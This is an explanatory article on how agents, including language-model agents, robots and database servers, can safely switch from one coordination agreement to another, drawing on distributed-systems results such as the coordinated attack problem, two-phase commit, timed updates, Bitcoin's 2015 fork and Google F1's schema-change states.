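# Keeping AI agents safe while they change the agreements that coordinate them

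## What happens when agents change an agreement

In computing, an agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings, chooses actions towards a goal and then observes the results. Many recent agents run on large language models, so they can follow instructions in ordinary prose. Warehouse robots and driverless vehicles are agents too. Agents that work side by side have to agree on who goes first, who owns which file, what a message means and who has a vote.

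The terms of an agreement change while agents are working under it, as when a software team reorganises, a supplier alters its order form, or a fleet operator issues new right-of-way rules. Even if the old and new terms are each safe, changing from one to the other can cause a collision, a deadlock, lost data or a broken promise. Research on this problem is spread across several fields. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory for networks and parallel programs, control engineers encountered related problems in machines that switch between modes, and game theorists have studied what happens when people renegotiate a deal.

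### Agreements and commitments

An *agreement* is the set of terms by which agents coordinate at a given time. It can be a protocol, an interface, a rule of priority or a division of work. "Protocol" is a narrower term, which *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) uses for rules that fix the format, sequence and meaning of messages. Two organisations can follow such rules fully without having settled who owns a task, what counts as proof that someone has done it, or who may revise a commitment. *Relic* (2026), a paper on long-lived organisations of agents, treats this gap as a separate research problem.

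Agents can also interpret the same message differently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, gives the example of an order with three fields: coffee, 03-07-2026 and 18. The buyer's agent reads this as 18 bags for 7 March, while the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates for 3 July. Each has handled the record correctly by its own conventions, and no software raises an error. A company can cause the same mismatch by changing its date convention halfway through a contract, even with a partner that understood its messages the week before.

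A *commitment* is a promise by one agent to another to do something, which the other may rely on. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) writes a commitment as ⟨A, y, φ, α⟩, meaning that agent A owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds. For example, suppose a chat assistant has told Alice it will book a room once the agenda is final. The assistant is A, Alice is y, the agenda being final is φ and booking the room is α. Alice can release the assistant from the promise, and so can a person she has named to decide or one whom the operator's policy authorises, but by default her manager cannot.

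A commitment can therefore outlive the agreement it was made under. Suppose the team adopts a new division of work that gives room bookings to another agent. The first assistant still owes Alice a room unless she releases the assistant from that commitment or the operator's policy lets the team's decision release it.

### The stages of a transition

A *transition* is the whole process of replacing an old agreement with a new one, from the first proposal until nothing depends on the old terms. First someone proposes new terms, then whoever has the right to decide adopts them. Adoption alone doesn't change any agent's behaviour. Each agent starts to act on the new agreement at its own moment, called its *activation*. The old terms are retired last, which can be long after the last activation, because a half-finished delivery or a stored record may still depend on them. The *mixed interval*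 is the part of the transition when some agents act on the old agreement and others on the new one.

Internet engineers have long experience of such changes. In *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, an Internet Architecture Board document, Thaler (2017) divides the process of replacing one technology with an incompatible one into pilot, coexistence, deprecation and removal. He advises planners to state the conditions for moving from each phase to the next. Removal might wait for a set date, as when US regulators ended analogue television broadcasts on 12 June 2009, or until use of the old mechanism falls below some level. The alternative to coexistence is a "flag day", when everybody replaces the old mechanism at once, but Thaler considers that impractical or even impossible when many parties take part. Some transitions never reach removal. For example, the designers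 of HTTP/2, a newer version of the protocol that carries web pages, did not plan to remove HTTP/1.1.

### Safety and liveness

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished two kinds of claim to prove about programs running in parallel. A *safety property* is a claim that something bad never happens, for example that two robots are never in the same junction at once. A *liveness property* is a claim that something good eventually happens, for example that every waiting robot gets through.

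Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of such sequences. Write σᵢ for the first i states of an execution σ. Then:

- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢ followed by β lies outside P for every continuation β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every finite beginning α, there is some continuation β such that α followed by β lies in P.

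A safety violation, such as a collision between robots, happens at an identifiable point and cannot be repaired afterwards. A liveness property can always still be satisfied later, so a robot that has waited an hour may still get through. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property, in this sense of the word, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so the two kinds cover any requirement on a sequence of states. A designer needs both, because robots that never move would avoid collisions but never get through.

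### Two robots at a junction

Two robots reach a junction at the same time, one heading north and one heading east. The junction has room for only one of them. Neither can see the other in time to react, so each relies on the rule in its own memory. The old rule lets the northbound robot go first, and the new rule lets the eastbound robot go first. Each robot could have either rule in memory, so there are four possible combinations.

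| Northbound robot follows | Eastbound robot follows | What they do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | Old rule | Northbound goes, eastbound waits | Safe |
| New rule | New rule | Northbound waits, eastbound goes | Safe |
| Old rule | New rule | Both go | Collision |
| New rule | Old rule | Both wait | Deadlock |

Suppose two robots that share a junction are replacing a rule that gives the northbound robot priority with one that gives the eastbound robot priority. Either rule works if both robots follow it, but they can fail if they switch at different times. If the eastbound robot switches first, each robot's rule gives it priority, and they meet in the middle. If the northbound robot switches first, each robot's rule tells it to wait, so neither moves. No exchange of messages over an unreliable link can guarantee that both switch at the same instant, but an interim rule can make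 the junction safe even if they don't.

Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock as a safety property, because a deadlock is a bad event that happens at a definite point. They class guaranteed service, meaning that every request eventually gets a response, as a liveness property. At the junction, the deadlock lasts only as long as the two robots keep their current rules. Once the eastbound robot activates the new rule, it drives off and the northbound robot follows. A late update therefore only delays the robots, but if the update never arrives, both wait forever and guaranteed service fails.

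Suppose an engineer runs a thousand trials with both robots on the old rule and a thousand with both on the new. She sees no collisions or deadlocks, but she hasn't tested the transition, when one robot follows the old rule and the other follows the new. The number of untested combinations grows quickly with the number of robots. Ten robots that may each hold either rule have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and testing each rule alone covers only two of them. If the robots activate the new rule one at a time, they pass through nine mixed combinations. Which nine depends on the order in which they activate it, and there are more than 3.6 million possible orders.

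In 1977, Lamport had already given up on exhaustive testing because processes that run at their own speeds can interleave their steps in an enormous number of ways. He used a two-part proof instead. In his example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. He first checks that each process, taken alone, satisfies its own assertions. He then checks that no step by one process invalidates an assertion the other relies on. He says explicitly that the first check does not imply the second.

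The junction fits this scheme. A northbound robot following the old rule relies on the assertion that the eastbound robot stands still while the northbound one crosses. That assertion becomes false when the eastbound robot activates the new rule. The proof therefore has to include activation among its steps, which a proof that treats the rules as fixed does not do.

Research on language-model agents has reached similar conclusions. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that pass every individual evaluation can still fail as a system, and they recommend testing the assembled system over many rounds of interaction. *TraceFix* (2026), which describes a method for checking and repairing agents' coordination protocols, attributes races and deadlocks to orders of events that designers rarely test. It also warns against reflexively adding locks around shared resources, because badly specified locks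 replace races (the collision at the junction) with deadlocks (the standstill).

### Where agents change terms while they work

Shared codebases are the clearest example. Reid and colleagues report that contributors to the open-source project OpenClaw use coding agents that work in parallel under the project's licence, contribution agreement and maintainer review. Agents in such settings often coordinate through the work they share. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe a shared document that lets agents lock a section or see that another agent has locked it. Suppose a project moves from locking whole files to locking single functions. One agent, still on the old terms, checks the list of locked files, while another, on the new terms, checks the list of locked functions. Both find no lock and write to the same file, so one loses its work even though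 each followed the rule it had.

A tool's interface can change without an agent noticing. Many language-model agents use external tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard under which a server publishes a list of its tools. The agent reads a description of each tool in ordinary language and composes the call at run time. Bădică and colleagues judge this more flexible than the older practice, in which an agent picked a known operation from a formal interface, but also less predictable and harder to verify. An agent that read last week's description can keep making well-formed calls after the tool's owner has changed what a field means.

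The protocols are also still changing. Two of the nine that Sander and colleagues classified let agents negotiate the structure of their messages at runtime, so terms can routinely change in the middle of a job. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) describes rival AI companies working together, as of November, on protocols for agents.

Trade between organisations' agents is more advanced in some markets than in others. Retailers run pricing systems that respond to competitors' live prices many times a day, and advertisers' and publishers' systems bid against each other in auctions that clear within milliseconds. Most of these systems are not language-model agents. Among language-model agents, consumers' personal agents have started to use companies' customer-facing services, according to Reid and colleagues. In other markets, one party is still a person.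 Walmart's negotiating agents, which the company Pactum supplies, deal with human suppliers, and the agents that book freight for DHL and Ryder deal largely with human carriers.

AI agents appear close to making binding deals between organisations. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, volunteers from one company told the language model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals for them. Those agents served different people within a single organisation, so the trial provides evidence about bargaining but little about dealings between firms. In June 2026 Mastercard launched a service that lets AI agents complete transactions among themselves, as PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) reports. Mistakes in deals between organisations tend to be hard to undo, because once an agent has made a binding commitment,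 its own organisation cannot reverse it alone and has to rely on the partner's goodwill, the contract or a court.

The junction example applies almost literally to vehicle fleets, where the terms of the agreement are priority rules, routes and the meanings of signals between vehicles. When an operator sends out an update, some vehicles receive it in the depot, some in the middle of a journey, and some only after they regain a connection.

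Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organisations seldom connect their agents by design. More often, agents that serve different people meet through a shared document, calendar or codebase. If anything, this is a reason to take transitions seriously, because nobody is in charge of changing the terms between agents that meet by accident. Designed systems are not much better prepared. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the life of such a system into five phases and places the choice of roles and protocols in the first, before the agents begin work. Agents adapt in the last phase, but only by revising their own policies in light of experience. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for agents that act for several different parties, leaves a full handover from one coordinator to another for future work.

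### Four sources of hazard

*Mixed versions* are the hazard in the table: agents that act on different agreements at the same time, each correctly.

*Unfinished work* causes trouble even if every agent switches at once. If the northbound robot enters the junction under the old rule and both robots switch to the new rule while it is still inside, the eastbound robot gains priority and drives into it. The robots always agree on the rule, but they collide because the new rule doesn't account for a crossing that began under the old one. The same problem affects promises, as in the example of Alice's room when the team redivides its work.

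*Physical state carried over* means speed, position and momentum, which a decision cannot reset. Suppose the northbound robot is travelling at 2 metres per second and is 1 metre short of the junction when the new rule requires it to wait. If it can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs v²/2a = 2 metres to stop, so it cannot comply and stops 1 metre inside the junction, even though it activated the new rule promptly.

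*Incentives* matter because agents act for owners who gain or lose by the change. Thaler observes that transitions go most easily when those who bear the burden also get the benefits. A party that gains only after many others have moved tends to delay. At the junction, the northbound robot's owner loses time under the new rule and so has a reason to activate it late, while the eastbound robot's owner gains time and has a reason to activate it early. If both owners act on these incentives, the northbound robot will still be following the old rule when the eastbound robot is following the new one, and the two will collide.

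## Why agents cannot all switch at once

The two robots at the junction would be safe if they changed rules at the same instant. To arrange that while working, they have to exchange messages, and a radio link sometimes loses one. Computer scientists used a puzzle about two generals to work out what such an exchange can achieve.

### The coordinated attack problem

The puzzle first appeared in Gray's *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978). *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army camped on hills above an enemy-held valley. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan to attack yet. They communicate by a messenger who takes an hour to make the trip and may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack unless sure that the other will too.

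Suppose General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. A cannot tell that it arrived, so A waits for an acknowledgement before attacking. B knows this, so B will not attack until A confirms receiving the acknowledgement. The sender of each new message has the same doubt about whether it arrived.

To prove that no cleverer exchange works, suppose that some protocol guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, and that it sometimes leads them to attack. Of all the cases in which they attack, take one with the fewest delivered messages, n. This n cannot be zero, because generals who hear nothing stay in camp. Say that A sent the last message to arrive. Suppose the enemy instead captures that messenger and every later one. A has received the same messages as before, so A still attacks. The protocol guarantees that B also attacks, so the generals attack after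 only n − 1 deliveries, which contradicts the choice of n.

The proof applies to the robots if "attack" means "activate the new rule" and each robot stays on the old rule when it hears nothing. It does not apply if both robots had the change and its starting date before they left the depot, because they then need no further message.

Halpern and Moses note that generals can succeed if they accept a high probability of coordinating instead of certainty. If the link loses each message independently with probability 0.1, a robot that sends six copies will lose all of them in one of every million attempts on average. This estimate doesn't hold if a single fault, such as a broken radio, loses all six. It also helps if the northbound robot switches before telling the other, because a lost message then causes a deadlock instead of a collision.

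### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses traced the generals' difficulty to what each can know about the other. In their usage, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation consistent with what the agent has observed, so a simple machine can know things. Write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows φ", E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. The fact φ is *common knowledge* if every level holds:

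Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

The meaning of a red traffic light is common knowledge among licensed drivers. Halpern and Moses give a new communication convention in a computer network as one example of something its designers would like to make common knowledge.

Their impossibility proof has two steps. The first shows that generals who follow a correct protocol have common knowledge of the attack whenever they attack. A decides from what A has observed, so A also attacks in every other situation that looks the same to A. Because the protocol is correct, B attacks in all of those situations too. A therefore knows that both are attacking, and B knows it by the same reasoning. Since this holds whenever they attack, each also knows that the other knows, and so on without end. The second step shows that if messages can fail to arrive, exchanging them can make a fact common knowledge only if it would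 have become common knowledge with no messages arriving. Generals who receive no messages do not attack, so an attack can never become common knowledge, and by the first step they never attack.

Letting agents switch at different times does not solve the problem by itself. Halpern and Moses also proved that no protocol can provide even the weaker guarantee that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack too. So if agents keep the old terms when they hear nothing, and a link between them can fail permanently, some agents may stay on the old terms forever while others use the new ones.

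A link that resends each message until it arrives removes that obstacle but leaves the timing uncertain. Suppose a message takes either no time or ε seconds, and the receiver cannot tell which. The sender has to wait ε seconds to know that the receiver has it. The receiver doesn't know when the message was sent, so the sender has to wait until 2ε for the next level of knowledge, until 3ε for the one after that, and so on without ever reaching common knowledge. Halpern and Moses conclude that practical systems, which always have some such uncertainty, cannot strictly attain new common knowledge. A perfect shared clock would remove the difficulty, because the sender could write the sending time in the message and both sides could tell when ε seconds had passed.

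Moses later argued that the definition had been too strict. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) considers what each party knows at its own event, such as sending or receiving a message, instead of at one shared instant. In its version of the puzzle, the generals want to attack at sundown and need an hour to prepare. An emissary leaves around noon, takes one to two hours and always arrives. The first general can begin preparing when the emissary leaves and the second when the emissary arrives, so both are ready in time even though they act on the message at different moments. But the emissary must always arrive, so the new definition does not help agents whose messages can be lost. The result gives designers a reason to prioritize reliable delivery and spare time over exact simultaneity.

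### Two-phase commit

Databases face a similar problem when one transaction changes records at several sites. The classic solution, *two-phase commit*, aims only for every site to reach the same decision, at whatever time. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, set out the steps. Applied to agents that adopt new terms under a coordinator, they are:

1. One agent stores the new terms, enters a *prepared* state and tells the coordinator. From then on it cannot back out alone.
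2. The coordinator asks every other agent to prepare.
3. Each of them prepares and replies, or refuses.
4. If all have prepared, the coordinator records the decision to commit and sends it to everyone. If an agent refuses or takes too long, the coordinator tells everyone to abort.

This takes 3N − 1 messages for N agents, or 29 for ten robots. The protocol guarantees that no agent commits while another aborts, even if messages are lost or machines crash.

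The commit messages still arrive at different times, so a prepared robot has to stay out of the junction while it waits. Neither rule is safe for it to use, since the other robot may already have committed to the new rule, or the coordinator may still abort the change. If each robot also finishes any crossing before it prepares, the junction is safe throughout. A robot commits only after all have prepared, so a robot using the new rule can meet only robots that are also using it or are standing still.

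The agents have to pause during the switch, and a crash can make the pause long. If the coordinator fails after every agent has prepared, the agents that have heard nothing cannot tell whether it decided to commit or abort. They may not be able to find out by asking each other. Gray and Lamport note that the coordinator typically runs on the same machine as the agent that started the process, so when that machine fails, the one agent that might have learned the decision fails too. The others remain blocked until someone repairs the machine.

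Appointing a replacement coordinator is hard. Gray and Lamport point out that a standard textbook account doesn't explain what an agent should do when two machines both claim to be in charge, and that preventing this is as difficult as the original problem. Their solution, Paxos Commit, uses 2F + 1 coordinators and continues as long as F + 1 of them work, so three coordinators can tolerate one crash. It relies on decisions by overlapping majorities and sends more messages. It guarantees progress only while machines and messages are reasonably prompt, because Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee progress if it makes no timing assumptions and must survive a single fault.

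Ordinary software should handle these steps, not a conversation between language models. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) found in *Can AI Agents Agree?* that groups of small models agreed on a valid number in only 41.6% of runs, even though every message arrived and no agent was hostile.

### Switching at an agreed time

Agents with synchronised clocks can avoid waiting for a final message by agreeing to switch at a set time. The operator must send the order early enough to reach every agent before then, and the agents must allow for clock errors and for crossings already under way.

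Let e be the largest amount by which any robot's clock differs from true time, and let c be the longest time a robot takes to cross the junction. Suppose each robot stops entering when its own clock reads T − q, and activates the new rule when its own clock reads T. The robot with the slowest clock may still enter just before true time T − q + e, and it leaves the junction by T − q + e + c. The robot with the fastest clock activates the new rule at true time T − e. The first must be out before the second can enter, so

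T − q + e + c ≤ T − e, which gives **q ≥ c + 2e**.

For c = 4 s and e = 0.05 s, the quiet period q must be at least 4.1 s. If T is noon and q is 4.1 s, the robot whose clock is furthest behind can enter as late as 11:59:55.95. It is clear of the junction at 11:59:59.95, exactly when the robot whose clock is furthest ahead may start under the new rule. The junction is idle for about four seconds at most, and for only about a tenth of a second if a robot enters just before the quiet period begins.

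The error e includes delays in carrying out an order as well as clock errors. In *Timed Consistent Network Updates*, Mizrahi, Saat and Moses (2015) studied networks in which a central controller tells switches to change their forwarding rules at a set time. The best clock protocols keep switches within a microsecond of each other, but on their testbed of software switches, execution delays could make updates about 1.3 milliseconds late (the 99.9th percentile). *Survey of Consistent Software-Defined Network Updates* (2016) also notes that execution times are unpredictable. If a robot's software can take another 0.2 s to respond, a cautious designer sets e to 0.25 s and the quiet period to 4.5 s. A language-model agent that reads new instructions only between steps could be minutes late.

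Mizrahi and colleagues also show why c belongs in the formula. Even if every switch changes its rules at exactly T, packets already in the network pass through one switch under the old rules and the next under the new ones. Perfect clocks would reduce the junction's quiet period only from 4.1 s to 4 s.

Operators have to judge how early to send the order, because networks have no firm maximum delay. In 20 sets of measurements that Mizrahi and colleagues analysed, the 99.999th percentile of the round-trip time averaged 19 times the mean. Operators therefore choose a delay that messages rarely exceed and accept the risk that a robot misses the order and keeps driving under the old rule after T. The operator can collect acknowledgements and then confirm the switch, but the confirmation can get lost too. A robot that has acknowledged the order but received no confirmation is in the same position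 as a prepared agent whose coordinator has crashed. It has to stop when the quiet period starts and wait.

The method works at very large scale when clocks and delivery are good enough. *Spanner* (2012), the paper on Google's worldwide database, describes a clock interface that reports how uncertain its reading is. This interface lets Google change the database's table definitions everywhere in a single step, even while transactions are running.

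### Announcing a rule and enforcing it

All these methods rely on agents doing what they said they would do. A Bitcoin failure in July 2015 shows what can happen when they don't. Bitcoin is a shared ledger of payments. Computers called miners compete to add blocks of transactions, each built on an earlier block, and the network accepts the valid chain with the most computing work behind it. No coordinator can order miners to stop or upgrade.

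That year, Bitcoin's developers tightened the signature format with a change called BIP 66. Miners signalled support by marking their blocks as version 3. Once 950 of the last 1,000 blocks carried that mark, upgraded miners would reject any version 2 block. The count reached 950 early on 4 July. Soon afterwards BTC Nuggets, a small miner that had not upgraded, produced a version 2 block. The plan allowed for that, because the upgraded majority would ignore such blocks.

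But two large mining pools built on the invalid block. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks*, F2Pool added four blocks and AntPool added one. The resulting invalid chain of six blocks lasted from 02:10 to 03:50 UTC, and a second, of three blocks, followed on 5 July. Wallets that did not check the new rule could show payments as confirmed when they were not, and Bitcoin's website advised users of lightweight wallets to wait for 30 extra confirmations.

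Raystonn asked the developers' mailing list, an hour into the first fork, whether the network was rejecting the change (*Fork of invalid blocks due to BIP66 violations*, 2015). Gregory Maxwell replied that nearly half of the network's computing power seemed to be mining without full checks. He wrote that the developers had known of this kind of failure and had set the threshold so high partly for that reason. Peter Todd explained that miners skip the checks because a block's short header reaches them seconds before the rest of the block, and they earn slightly more if they start work on it immediately. Tier Nolan added that the headers alone contained enough information to reject this chain, so the missing check would have taken almost no extra work.

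The miners that skipped the check had signalled that they would enforce BIP 66, and several large ones together lost more than $50,000 of income. The 95% threshold measured announced support, but about half of the computing power was not enforcing the rule. Raising the threshold to 99% would not have fixed this. A robot's acknowledgement shows only that it has received the new rule, so an operator can test enforcement before setting T, for example by sending each robot a practice request that the rule forbids and checking that it refuses.

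### A pause or a mixed interval

Agents cannot all activate new terms at the same instant, so for a while some will be on the old terms and others on the new. If agents on different terms deal with each other during that time, the old and new terms must be safe in combination. Otherwise, those agents must stop dealing with each other until they are on the same terms, which delays someone's work.

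The length of the pause depends mostly on c. A four-second pause at a junction does little harm. For coding agents that share a codebase, c is the longest time that a task started under the old terms can run. If that is three hours, the agents must start no new tasks in the three hours before the switch, and the accuracy of their clocks hardly matters.

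## Running two versions at once

A pause prevents agents working under different terms from dealing with each other directly, but an agent that starts under the new terms still reads orders, files and records that other agents wrote under the old ones. Engineers who run large databases have long dealt with failures caused by both direct dealings and leftover records.

### How mixed versions fail

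A distributed database runs the same software on many machines. To upgrade it, operators either stop every machine and restart them all on the new version (a full-stop upgrade) or restart the machines one at a time while the others keep working (a rolling upgrade). *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examines 123 failures that occurred only because of such an upgrade in eight widely used systems that store or process data. It excludes ordinary bugs in the new version, which would also appear on a fresh installation.

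They found the cases by searching the projects' public bug trackers for resolved reports with "upgrade" in the title or, for newer reports, anywhere in the text. They then drew reports at random from each system, and at least two people examined each failure. The Cassandra database and the HDFS file system supplied 82 of the 123 cases. The sample also misses failures that operators never reported, perhaps because they went back to the old version.

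Of these failures, 67% affected all or most users. An earlier study found that only 24% of all bugs did. It covered a partly different set of systems, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. Zhang and colleagues could establish the timing of 112 failures, and 70 of them (63%) were discovered only after the developers had released the new version.

About two thirds of the failures occurred because two versions made incompatible assumptions about the same data. The data was in storage in 60% of those cases and in network messages in 40%. Messages cause these failures only in a rolling upgrade, when both versions run together. Stored data also causes them in a full-stop upgrade, so stopping the system does not prevent them all.

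Most of the other failures came from a conflict between the upgrade procedure and normal work. In one HDFS case, a program waited 30 seconds for a machine to restart, which was long enough for an ordinary restart but not for an upgrade. The program then marked the machine as permanently bad and wrote new data with one copy too few.

### One failure step by step

The failure that Cassandra's developers filed as CASSANDRA-4195 began with a sensible change to how the database identifies versions of its schema, the description of its tables. Each machine in a Cassandra cluster, called a node, holds a copy of the schema. To keep the copies the same, each node announces an identifier for the version it holds. Up to Cassandra 1.0, the identifier contained the time of the latest schema change, and nodes compared times to see whose schema was newer. DataStax's *The Schema Management Renaissance in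 Cassandra 1.1* (2012) explains that two changes made at about the same time could reach nodes in different orders and leave them in disagreement. Cassandra 1.1 therefore switched to a checksum, a short code computed from the schema's contents. Either method works if all the nodes use the same one.

In April 2012, Patterson's *error in log when upgrading multi-node cluster to 1.1* reported a node-by-node upgrade of a three-node test cluster from 1.0.9 to 1.1.0. After its upgrade, the first node announced a checksum. The nodes still on 1.0.9 tried to read a time from the checksum, which contained none, and raised the fatal error "Not a time-based UUID".

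A developer had seen the same error in January. In *upgrade problems from 1.0 to trunk*, Yaskevich pointed out that suppressing the error would not be enough, because nodes with different kinds of identifier would never agree that they held the same schema.

Zhang and colleagues write that the whole cluster stops working. But Talbot (2012), who hit the error while testing an upgrade from 1.0.9 to 1.1.5, described a milder failure in which the cluster could not agree on its schema and blocked any change to it.

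The Apache Cassandra developers fixed the old version. With their patch, a 1.0 node first checks whether the identifier it has received contains a time. If it doesn't, the node does not try to merge schemas and logs a warning to upgrade every node to 1.1 or later before changing the schema. Talbot concluded that operators had to install 1.0.11 or a later 1.0 release before starting on 1.1. Such a release could work alongside both 1.0.9 and 1.1.

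### Finding these failures before release

A small test would have caught CASSANDRA-4195, since two nodes with default settings are enough to trigger it. None of the 123 failures needed more than three nodes, and close to 90% needed no special timing. This suggests that testing is more manageable than the millions of possible activation orders for ten robots might imply. The 90% figure is probably a little high, because failures that depend on timing are hard to reproduce and are likely to be underrepresented in a sample of resolved reports.

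Developers missed the failures largely because their test frameworks ran one version at a time. When Zhang and colleagues reran existing tests across an upgrade, they found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems.

Five years later, such bugs are still turning up. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that generates upgrade tests by fuzzing, which means trying many random inputs and building on those that produce something new. An upgrade can take minutes, which is too slow to repeat after every input. The tool therefore examines the data the old version is about to save, and prioritises tests that put unusual values into structures whose definitions differ between the versions. After the upgrade, it sends the same read commands to the new version and compares the results with the old version's.

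An older Cassandra bug shows why random testing alone rarely succeeds. After an upgrade from 2.2 to 3.0, a request for one row could return two. This happened only if someone had deleted the table's last column and the row ended exactly at the edge of a storage block.

UpFuzz, a testing tool from Han and colleagues, found 15 previously unknown data-format bugs in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HDFS and HBase. Six crash the cluster and four lose or corrupt data. Developers have confirmed eight and fixed three of those. The team tested only full-stop upgrades on small clusters, so all 15 bugs occur even though the two versions never run side by side. They have not yet used UpFuzz on rolling upgrades, where agents on both versions also exchange messages.

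### Adding an index in Google's F1 database

Testing can find a bad combination of versions, but Google's engineers wanted a method that rules such combinations out. Their database F1 held the data for Google's advertising business, so they could not take it offline. It ran on about 1,500 servers, which all read and wrote the same stored data but each had its own copy of the schema. Spanner, the database where F1 stores its data, changes schemas by switching at an agreed time. F1 could not do this because it kept no list of running servers.

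In 2013, Rae, Rollins and colleagues showed in *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1* that even a routine change can corrupt data when two versions run at once. Suppose engineers add an index to a table of customers, a second list sorted by city that lets a server find every customer in Oslo without reading the whole table. Server A has the new schema, with the index, and server B still has the old one.

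1. A adds a customer, Ines, in Oslo. It writes her row and an index entry.
2. B deletes Ines. B's schema contains no index, so B removes only the row.
3. A looks up Oslo in the index and finds a customer who no longer exists.

The opposite error can happen just as easily. If B, still on the old schema, adds Omar in Oslo, it writes no index entry, so A's search misses him. Both servers followed their schemas correctly, but the entry is still missing after B receives the new schema.

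Rae and colleagues addressed this by adding two states between having no index and having a working one. In the *delete-only* state, servers remove index entries when they delete rows but do not add any. In the *write-only* state, servers keep the index up to date but do not read it.

| State of the index | Server adds a row | Server deletes a row | Server searches by city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Writes the row | Removes the row | Ignores the index |
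| Delete-only | Writes the row | Removes the row and any entry | Ignores the index |
| Write-only | Writes the row and an entry | Removes the row and any entry | Ignores the index |
| Public | Writes the row and an entry | Removes the row and the entry | Can use the index |

### The pairwise condition

To decide which versions can run together, Rae and colleagues first define consistency. Stored data d is consistent with a schema S, written d ⊨ S, if it contains everything S requires and nothing S rules out. A change from schema S₁ to schema S₂ is safe if, for every d with d ⊨ S₁ and d ⊨ S₂:

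- every operation under S₁ leaves the data consistent with S₂, and
- every operation under S₂ leaves the data consistent with S₁.

The second requirement is needed even though S₁ is about to disappear, because some servers are still working on S₁ and nothing guarantees what they do to data that breaks their schema. Ines's leftover entry came about because A wrote something that B's schema had no place for, and B then handled it wrongly.

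The condition covers any number of servers running any mixture of the two versions. Each operation keeps the data consistent with both schemas, so any sequence of operations does too. A designer who proves this for each kind of operation does not have to test all 1,024 combinations of versions on ten servers. Lamport's second check, that no process invalidates what another relies on, works the same way.

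The neighbouring states in the table meet the condition:

- *Absent and delete-only.* Neither kind of server creates index entries, so none can be left behind.
- *Delete-only and write-only.* Some servers create entries, and the others remove them correctly. Some rows have no entry, but no server reads the index yet.
- *Write-only and public.* Every server maintains the index fully. Before this step, a background process adds the missing entries for older rows. It must wait until all servers have reached write-only, or a server still on delete-only could add a row that the process then misses.

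States more than one step apart do not meet this condition. If some servers are in the absent state and others are in write-only, Ines's index entry remains after her row is deleted. If some are in delete-only and others are in public, Omar is missing from the search results. Each server therefore has to pass through every state, and no server may be more than one state behind another. The condition is symmetric, so engineers can remove an index by taking the same steps in reverse.

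### Leases

F1 uses leases to keep its servers in step. A *lease* is a permission that expires at a known time unless the holder renews it. Each F1 server has a lease on its schema, typically for several minutes, and renews it by reading the current schema from storage. A server that cannot renew its lease shuts down. Google publishes at most one new schema per lease period. Once a full period has passed since the latest schema was published, every server either uses it or can no longer save changes.

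An agent with a lease stops if it hears nothing, whereas the two generals carried on as before. The operator therefore only has to wait for the leases to expire, and doesn't need a reply from each server or even a list of the servers.

A slow write could still start under a valid lease and take effect much later. F1 therefore gives each write a deadline, after which the storage system refuses it. This means F1 does not depend on a server to stop itself, whereas in Bitcoin's 2015 failure nothing forced the miners to apply the rule they had announced.

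A simple change takes 10 to 20 minutes. Rae and colleagues examined 19 changes over about ten weeks. During the changes, the median time for a write rose from 107 to 179 milliseconds, while the median time for a query rose by only 3.5%. The servers handled more than 50 million operations while changes were under way. While working out the proof, the engineers found two subtle bugs in the code they were already running.

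Later databases use the same states and shorten or lengthen the wait. In CockroachDB, nodes release their old leases early when notified of a new schema, according to Cockroach Labs' *How online schema changes are possible in CockroachDB* (2023). The change waits for a lease to expire only if some node fails to respond.

TiDB's developers had to handle transactions that start before a change and finish two states later. F1 cuts off such late writes. PingCAP's *Metadata Lock* describes a system that instead delays the next state until the old transactions finish. Users don't lose work this way, but one forgotten transaction can hold up the change until an administrator ends that transaction.

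### An interim rule for the junction

If each robot always reached the junction from the same side, the operator could prevent collisions by switching the northbound robots first. But a robot in a fleet may head north on one trip and east on the next. Whatever order the operator switches them in, a robot with the new rule can therefore be heading east when it meets one with the old rule heading north, and both will go.

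The operator can insert an interim rule: *do not enter the junction, and if you are already inside, drive out*. This rule is safe when paired with itself or with either of the other rules.

| Northbound robot follows | Eastbound robot follows | What they do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | Interim rule | Northbound goes, eastbound waits | Safe |
| Interim rule | Old rule | Both wait | Safe, but nobody moves |
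| Interim rule | Interim rule | Both wait | Safe, but nobody moves |
| Interim rule | New rule | Northbound waits, eastbound goes | Safe |
| New rule | Interim rule | Both wait | Safe, but nobody moves |

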